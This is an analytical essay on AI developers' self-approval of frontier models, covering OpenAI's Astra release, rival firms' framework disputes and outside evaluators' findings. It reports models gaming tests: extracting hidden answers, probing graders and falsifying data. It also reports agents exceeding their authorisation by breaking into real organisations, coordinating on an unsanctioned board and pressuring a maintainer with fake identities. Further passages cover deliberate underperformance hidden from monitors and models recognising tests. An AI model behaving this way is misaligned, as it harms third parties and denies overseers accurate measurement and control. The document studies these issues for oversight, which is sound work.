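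Gujarat adopted much of the package in 2015. J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, lists random assignment of auditors and a second check of their work. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds a fee fixed in advance. J-PAL is the researchers' own network and 3ie helped fund the study, so both organisations have an interest in its influence.

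### How far the result carries

The trial is strong evidence that the rules for appointing, paying and checking auditors changed what they reported. The evidence comes mainly from one industry, since around nine in ten of the plants that submitted audits made textiles, and the trial lasted two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat tests might eventually collude with the auditors.

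Pollution is also easy to measure twice. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment and compare the reading with a limit in milligrams. The plant may have changed its fuel or output in between, but such differences should mostly cancel out over hundreds of readings. It is harder to judge whether a pilot will understand a confusing set of alarms in time. Two honest teams could test different pilots in different scenarios and reach different answers. Paying an assessor for agreeing with a second assessor would then reward shared assumptions, even wrong ones.

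Random assignment would be difficult at Boeing too, because few people outside the company could assess a new flight-control system without months of preparation. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could do the same job. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer appointments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Payment is easier to change, since a central fund can pay specialists just as it pays generalists. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want AI companies and their auditors to explore alternatives like this.

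## How AI developers approve their own models

Factories in Gujarat had outside auditors, though the factories chose and paid them. AI developers' published policies do not require an outside body to approve a new model. The developers write the standard, run most of the tests and decide whether the model is ready.

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually work from a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* compares the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The frameworks vary in rigour and detail, but in each one the company defines levels of risk and promises particular precautions when a model reaches them. Gallagher writes as a critic, for the Midas Project,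 a watchdog group that tracks breaches of these policies.

### From safety framework to system card

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

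Each category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

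OpenAI's staff first run automated tests on the model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Staff are supposed to test a version that almost never refuses requests, because a determined attacker might get round the refusals. They should also use the best available harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions.

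The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as a team of internal safety leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and may ask for deeper study first, such as trials by human experts. It weighs all the evidence, so a test score alone does not determine the decision. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders accept or reject. For major releases, OpenAI publishes its tests and reasoning in a system card.

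| Step | Who does it at OpenAI | What outsiders may add |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the standard | OpenAI, whose Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds | Comments from researchers, industry bodies and governments |
| Runs the test | OpenAI's staff | Further tests, if OpenAI thinks the release needs them and a suitable tester is available |
| Judges the result | Safety Advisory Group | Expert opinions, if the group wants them |
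| Decides on release | OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a committee of its board | Nothing that the framework requires |

Gallagher reports that Anthropic, Google and xAI each write their own rules and judge their own performance against them.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a dangerous model can be released if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A medical school's panel produces a number that outsiders can compare with another school's, but OpenAI's standard has no such number. A critical blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says it is very unclear how much assurance against misuse would be enough.

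### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has classified as Critical in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, and build working attacks on them in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

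On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released Astra two days later, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

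OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI distrusts this result because, in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that to break in instead. OpenAI therefore built its own version from 20 flaws disclosed after the period covered by Astra's training data. On this version, Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

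OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in. The experts could supervise but not suggest ideas. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's defences. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra turned an ordinary user account on a well-defended operating system into one with full control in less than 12 hours.

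OpenAI chose the stricter classification even though it had arguments for staying below the threshold. It could have said that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems, and that Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not always prefer the convenient classification.

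### What an outsider could repeat

Outsiders can use only the public benchmarks, and an ordinary customer could not reproduce Astra's results even on those, because the standard version of the model refuses most of the tasks. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a demonstration attack, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved security defenders.

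An approved defender could get further but might still obtain different scores. On the SEC-bench Pro benchmark, OpenAI added an AI agent to check which flaw each attack had used, because the public scoring software could not reliably identify it. OpenAI reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer, and OpenAI's version may well be better. But if an outsider using the public software got a different score, that would not show that OpenAI had made a mistake.

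The browser and operating-system trials were the main evidence for the Critical classification, but they are also the hardest evidence to check. Outsiders cannot repeat them because OpenAI has, sensibly, withheld the names of the products while their makers fix the flaws. The makers can confirm that the flaws exist, but not that Astra found them without help.

### Whether the safeguards are good enough

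Before approving Astra, OpenAI had to decide whether the model was dangerous. It also had to judge whether its safeguards would stop people from misusing Astra and stop Astra from doing damage that nobody had asked for.

Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks (jailbreaks), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison is biased towards Astra because OpenAI used automated attackers to write prompts that would defeat earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so recognising tricks from training does not fully explain Astra's result.

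A reader can't judge whether a 91.5% refusal rate is sufficient without knowing how much risk OpenAI was prepared to accept. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. The real risk should be lower, since OpenAI runs further filters behind the model's refusals and can ban suspicious accounts, and four outside teams found no jailbreak serious enough to meet its criteria.

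The other danger had already occurred a few weeks before the August announcement, when OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then built a test with very hard tasks and a decoy system, to see whether a model would attack the decoy instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoy in 56% of tests when OpenAI turned off its production safeguards, while Astra never did.

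Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain more fully how the decoy test related to Astra's training. It also added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. One reason for caution is that models sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently outside it. When OpenAI replayed tasks from its own staff's coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test in 8.83% of cases, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

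OpenAI also monitors the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, staff told both models to give wrong answers on purpose and hide it. A monitor reading the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed.

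Astra did this only when instructed to, and it failed to hide other kinds of sabotage, which suggests that the ability has limits. But the finding affects the whole approval process, because staff judge a model's abilities mainly by its test results. Unlike a chimney undergoing an emissions inspection, a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. If a future model did something similar, even an honest developer could wrongly approve it.

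OpenAI published all of this about its own product, including results that make its safeguards look weaker. It has not published the full Safeguards Report or the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders can see the conclusion and much of the evidence, but they cannot tell whether anyone in the group disagreed with the conclusion.

### The biological threshold that Astra did not reach

OpenAI treated Astra as High but not Critical for biological and chemical weapons. High roughly means that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a known threat. Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, although OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be useful.

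A model's score can depend heavily on how refusals are counted. On 60 questions about practical know-how, Astra scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. This rule is cautious because it assumes the model knew the answer to every question it refused.

A model is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, three of them new, and Astra fell short on all of them:

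| What the model had to predict | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells package their contents | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear next in a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI chose the thresholds for the three new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the last test it also used a simple statistical baseline. Medical schools set pass marks in a similar way, but their panels of doctors know what a beginner's job involves, whereas nobody knows what score on a protein test would indicate that a model could help design a weapon. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to change them.

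Astra was also far below the thresholds on the two tests that OpenAI was retiring, so introducing new tests did not get it a better verdict. One of the two had a fault that outsiders would have struggled to find. The model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some earlier versions of the model inferred that exactly one would, from a label in the test software that included "single_true".

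An outsider could not repeat most of this assessment. The new tests use unpublished laboratory data, which keeps the answers out of the training data but also means other testers cannot get them. OpenAI also ran some of the tests on a non-public version of Astra that does not refuse dangerous requests.

Even with full access, confirming that a model lacks a capability is harder than confirming that it has one. One successful attack on a browser proves that Astra can break into it. A poor score on a protein test might mean that the model lacks the skill, or that OpenAI's staff used the wrong tools or instructions. OpenAI accepts this and describes its results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its finding that Astra is Critical in cyber is therefore better supported than its finding that Astra is not Critical in biology.

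The same is true of AI research, where OpenAI found that Astra was below the High threshold. A model at that threshold would help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One of the main tests uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, and Astra solved 78% of the tasks. Only OpenAI has the bugs and knows how its researchers worked in 2024.

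### OpenAI's instruction to halt

For Critical cyber capability, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 18 August, eleven days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI had not yet given that update. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was on hold, and much other Astra work had stopped until that work could meet the new security rules. Smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it formally classified Astra as Critical.

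OpenAI could argue that it did not break its rule, because the rule applies only once a model has reached Critical, and because by 1 September it had specified and built the safeguards. Its post of that date lists what safeguards for a Critical model must achieve, and it had announced many of the security requirements in August. A critic could answer that a company that cannot rule out Critical should treat the model as Critical, and that the rule was meant to have a standard ready beforehand. OpenAI published what the safeguards had to do in the same post in which it declared them sufficient.

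The safeguards may be good on either reading. By working with Astra, OpenAI may have learned more about what the model needed than it could have guessed in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework because many of its concerns were theoretical when it was written. That is a good reason to revise a standard, but the people applying this one can change it while a model is waiting for approval.

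### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it classified as High in cybersecurity. The classification led to a dispute in which the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had then failed to keep its own safety commitments (Fortune, 2026).

The argument is about safeguards against misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. Gallagher reports that OpenAI promised the safeguards that go with the High level in the introduction to its safety report, but acknowledged on a later page that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also carry out long tasks without direction. It added that it had no robust way to measure that ability.

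OpenAI's reading has some support, because the framework mentions long tasks done without direction in its description of the cyber risk, though not in its list of required safeguards. Another part of the framework lists a report on safeguards against misalignment as the response for any model at High or Critical. Two critics whom Gallagher cites, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. Their reading fits the text better. OpenAI's reading would also make the duty depend on an ability that the company could not properly measure.

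Anyone can compare the framework with the system card, so outsiders could repeat this part of the sign-off without access to the model. But they could not settle the question before the release, because nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to interpret its rules.

### Reported breaches at Google and xAI

Google promises to run new risk tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

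When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk tests, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing tests applied. Google later said that further safety tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, Google's name for this kind of report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

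This inference is plausible but unproven. The complaint doesn't depend on it, because a jump from 31% to 85% looks like a material increase in performance whichever underlying model Google used. If Google ran further tests, as it says, it may have kept its promise to test but left users unable to check. An outsider can repeat the reasoning benchmark, but not Google's unpublished safety tests.

xAI's rule was much clearer. Its framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. The company replied that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. Gallagher answers that a coding model often acts on its own, which makes dishonesty more dangerous. If xAI wanted an exemption for coding models, it could have written one into the framework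 a week earlier.

Gallagher puts a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, at 49%, just inside the limit. Readings just below a legal limit were a warning sign in Gujarat, but the researchers had hundreds of readings and repeat tests to compare them with. A single score of 49% could be accurate. Because xAI had named a benchmark and a limit, outsiders could see the first breach at once. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise of "sufficient" safeguards, so public criticism may fall hardest on the developers with the most precise rules.

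### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require the company to pause development if a model reached a certain capability before a particular safeguard was in place. Gallagher considers this the strongest commitment of any frontier developer. Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

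Karnofsky's explanation is partly a defence of the change. If admitting that a model is dangerous no longer forces the company to stop, its staff have less reason to deny it, and their reports may become more honest. But an honest report protects people only if someone acts on it, and the pledge was what had required Anthropic to act. Anthropic could also have kept the pledge and reduced the pressure on its staff by asking an outside panel to decide when a model had crossed a threshold. That would not have solved the competitive problem, because Anthropic would still have been the only company that had to stop. Gallagher concludes that such requirements need to apply to every developer.

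In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had partly swapped reputations, with OpenAI slowing down its most capable model. Anthropic replied that its commitment to developing AI safely had not changed.

OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit OpenAI, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

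Both companies have a second document for legal purposes. Gallagher describes Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written for a Californian law, as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy and without binding precautions. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI still bases its decisions on the Preparedness Framework and acknowledges that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. It could therefore drop those practices without breaking the law.

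### The case for letting developers decide

Developers have information that ordinary outside testers lack. OpenAI's own testers could read Astra's full reasoning and the internal rules behind its filters while they looked for ways round them. The critical blog post on OpenAI's framework notes in the companies' favour that people can use such a model only through its developer, which can withdraw it. It also says that small-scale misuse should come to light before anything larger happens. That is less reassuring for a model that can itself cause damage during training, before its release.

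Developers have also adopted safeguards that slow their work and cost them money. OpenAI reports that its new security rules caused great expense and delay, and that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) warns that the safeguards may also mistake customers' legitimate work for misuse and stop it, even when the work has nothing to do with security. OpenAI accepted some false fails to reduce false passes, as a careful examiner should.

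But OpenAI's caution over cyberattacks is only weak evidence that it was right about biology or AI research. Different staff may have judged different evidence, and the tests for the other two categories were less direct. If a developer tests ten models and classifies one as dangerous, that decision may be correct and expensive, but it doesn't show how many of the other nine deserved the same classification.

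Some cautious decisions also demand more of a developer than others. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in biology, so it could treat Astra as High without building a new kind of protection. A finding of Critical would have triggered another instruction to halt. The pressure that Karnofsky describes is greatest at thresholds like this. It is not always decisive, since OpenAI did cross such a threshold in cyber, but outsiders have only that one example.

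An auditor with access to internal records could learn more. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how a company makes safety decisions, as well as the model it releases. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors would see more confidential information and depend less on the company's word. The top two levels, at which an auditor could eventually rule out serious deception, are not yet feasible. Brundage leads an institute that promotes such audits, so he has a stake in the idea.

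Gallagher objects that an audit achieves little if the company has written an easy standard. An auditor who checked Anthropic against its legal compliance document would probably find that it had complied. For Astra, an auditor could avoid this problem by giving the confidential test results to a second group of experts, who would classify the model and judge its safeguards without knowing OpenAI's verdict. These experts would still depend on tests that OpenAI had designed and run, but any disagreement with OpenAI's verdict would show how much the decision had depended on who made it.

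## What outside evaluators found when they tested AI models

OpenAI designed, ran and judged most of the tests that supported Astra's release, but it also let outsiders test the model before release. They included the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and three specialist groups. Apollo Research tested for deception, SecureBio for biological risks, and Irregular for the ability to attack computer systems. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks, had assessed Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June.

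OpenAI included the outside results on Astra in its system card. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists the results the institute publishes itself. The outside evaluators agreed with the developer on some questions, but on others they disagreed or tested something else.

| Developer's conclusion | Inside evidence | Outside evidence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol is below High in AI research | OpenAI's own research tasks | METR got no reliable score, but judged Sol to be below Critical | Agree in part, because Critical is a higher threshold |
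| GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheats | Cases in OpenAI's system card | METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness | Agree |
| Claude Mythos Preview is ready for wider use inside Anthropic | A 24-hour review of its alignment | UK AISI measured its cyber skills | Measure different things |
| Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | Successful attacks on a browser and an operating system | Irregular saw a large improvement over Sol, but no success on fully hardened targets | Agree on the improvement, differ on the hardest targets |
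| Astra keeps to its authorised scope better than Sol | No attacks on a decoy, and half as many serious warnings in simulated coding work | UK AISI saw more unsanctioned attacks in simulation than from earlier OpenAI models | Differ |
| Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol | 60.9% success in medium-length samples, against 16.1% for Sol | UK AISI measured 93%, against 48% for Sol | Agree |
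| Astra handles dangerous biology requests safely | Safe answers to at least 97% of risky requests | SecureBio saw refusals of 82.9% of the requests it wanted refused | Measure different things |

### The same cyber tasks for rival models

UK AISI gives the same tasks to models from different companies, so its results can be compared across companies, as with the common items that medical schools shared. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes 95 short cyber tasks at four difficulty levels. On the expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

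The test has too few tasks for the small gap between the top two models to show which is the better attacker. Their lead over the other two is more convincing. The scores also depend on how much computing power the tester allows. UK AISI found that raising the usual limit changes both a model's measured ability and how fast models appear to be improving. Two honest testers who set different limits could therefore get different scores for the same model.

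UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute normally switched off developers' cyber filters for such tests to find out the most a model could do. A high score therefore shows what an attacker might achieve if the filters failed, but not whether the model would attack anything without being asked.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let Mythos Preview work more widely as an agent inside the company. Anthropic later acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that tests before deployment are necessary, but that developers should rely more on gradual release and continuous monitoring.

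### METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR usually summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day.

Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its trial submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to mark its work. R&D World reports that OpenAI also acknowledged cheating, as well as made-up research results, in its system card for the model.

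METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (the upper end is more than five years of full-time work).

The choice of rule matters most on long tasks, because the suite has few of them. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person a full day. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester ignores those four attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Depending on the rule, the same attempts therefore put the time horizon below, at or above one day.

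None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure can underrate a model that might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data on several of the long tasks, which are the most informative. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, although getting into the marking software may be a sign of cyber skill. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

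METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for doing so. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had reached the stronger conclusion that Sol was below the High threshold. METR's opinion therefore supports OpenAI's conclusion less than a separate measurement would have.

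### The break-in at Hugging Face

Sol's cheating spoiled a measurement in June, and a cyber test led to the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026).

The outside organisations METR and Redwood published reports on the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face on the same day as OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents were involved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that the agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message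 board. The main aim of the attack seemed to be to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

The outsiders and OpenAI seem to agree on the scale of the attack, which is useful. But an investigator who wants to study agents' reasoning needs transcripts that normally only the developer has. Hugging Face, by contrast, could detect a break-in on its own systems without OpenAI's help.

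### Outside tests that reached real targets

Outside testers had similar failures. Anthropic describes four incidents in cyber tests built by the same evaluation partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the open internet. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the models broke into three real organisations, in tests dating back to April.

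Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known cases is some reassurance, but Anthropic was using its own model to check its own models for misconduct.

In UK AISI's incident, the institute had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of them acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

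The test consisted of 122 runs with seven models. UK AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are not reliable estimates of general rates of misbehaviour, because a faulty prompt in some runs made the task appear impossible without going out of bounds. Some runs also affected later ones, because agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, however, since some agents went out of bounds even with the correct instructions.

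UK AISI discovered the problem through its general security monitoring, because it had no real-time monitoring of the test itself. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. It is also adding real-time monitoring, tighter limits on internet access and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. METR is due to carry out an outside review of the incident.

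### Where outsiders disagreed with OpenAI about Astra

UK AISI built a new test from this kind of incident and used it on Astra before release. The model gets a very hard cyber task on which earlier attempts have failed, along with what looks like an internet connection left on by accident. Other AI models simulate everything on that connection, so Astra can't reach anything real.

Astra attacked software projects outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The clearer rule prevented most of the attacks, but people who set tasks can't think of everything to forbid. Astra often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply.

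On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) gives rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. Astra's rate is more than twice the 12% in OpenAI's system card, perhaps because the two counts cover different versions of the test.

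OpenAI had concluded from its own tests, including the decoy test, that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff, its monitor raised 34 serious warnings about Astra and 73 about Sol.

Both sets of results could be correct. Astra may be more careful than Sol in ordinary coding work but less careful when given a nearly impossible task and an open connection. If so, OpenAI's general claim is too broad. OpenAI published UK AISI's finding in the body of the system card, but the summary at the front describes Astra as better aligned and doesn't mention the finding.

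UK AISI also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring. Astra could solve much harder maths problems than Sol without writing out any reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Its time horizon on these problems was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, although some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. UK AISI did not test whether Astra evaded monitoring, and it made no claim about how well people could monitor the model overall.

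In its report on Sol, which had misbehaved fairly openly, METR said it was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and shared the incidents. METR warned that a later model that misbehaved much less might worry it more, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. Astra, released about ten weeks later, misbehaved less in OpenAI's tests and was better at hiding its reasoning when told to. That ability makes the fall in detected misbehaviour less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Astra conceals anything without being told to.

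### Biology, hidden instructions and hardened targets

SecureBio and OpenAI both tested Astra on virology questions that SecureBio had written. In OpenAI's test, Astra scored 55.8%, or 63.1% if every refusal counted as correct. SecureBio left out the questions Astra refused and got 57.8%. All three scores are far above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 31%, so the scoring rule didn't affect the conclusion. But because both tests used SecureBio's questions, their agreement doesn't show that those are the right questions to ask.

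OpenAI and SecureBio tested Astra's safeguards with different requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous biology requests and 97.0% of those that could have harmful or legitimate uses. In SecureBio's tests, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. SecureBio may simply have a stricter idea of what a model should refuse, and it has noted that answers other than refusals vary in risk. Both organisations found that Astra was slightly more likely than Sol to refuse harmless requests.

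Results can also look different depending on how testers count attempts. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or file to make an agent do something harmful, such as stealing data. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts. Gray Swan, an outside security company, used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that chance at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder, but both tests show a large improvement.

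Irregular's results were less alarming than OpenAI's. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes Irregular's main test as a set of attacks on current, off-the-shelf products in which nobody has planted a flaw. Astra completed 86 of 226 tasks and Sol completed 34. Neither solved any of the seven hardest. OpenAI's experts had seen Astra break into a hardened browser after they let it run for many hours with up to 64 helper agents. Irregular may have tried harder targets or allowed less computing power. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI has withheld the names of its targets.

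### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which is a problem for outside testers as much as for developers. Apollo tested Astra at two reasoning settings, the higher of which let the model reason for as long as it could. It found signs in Astra's written reasoning that the model recognised a test in 41.1% of samples at the lower setting and 50.6% at the higher. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the lower setting was 27.7%.

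Apollo's main result came from a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, in which Astra could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra recognised tests so often and Apollo had so little time.

In UK AISI's simulation, Astra's reasoning often mentioned the possibility that the internet was fake, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the 60 attacks would be much weaker evidence of danger. However, UK AISI points out that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond what they were permitted to do.

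A test on the real internet avoids some of this doubt, but it can harm people who never agreed to take part. Even a closed test environment may contain clues to what it is. In a trial that UK AISI described in April 2026, an open-source agent inside one of its test environments worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of its operators, despite initial countermeasures.

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls tests for misalignment "still nascent". They are harder than tests of ability because evaluators have to find out what a model will do, rather than what it can do. After its own incident, UK AISI said it could not yet tell how likely similar behaviour was in other contexts or outside tests.

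### What access evaluators had, and who could publish

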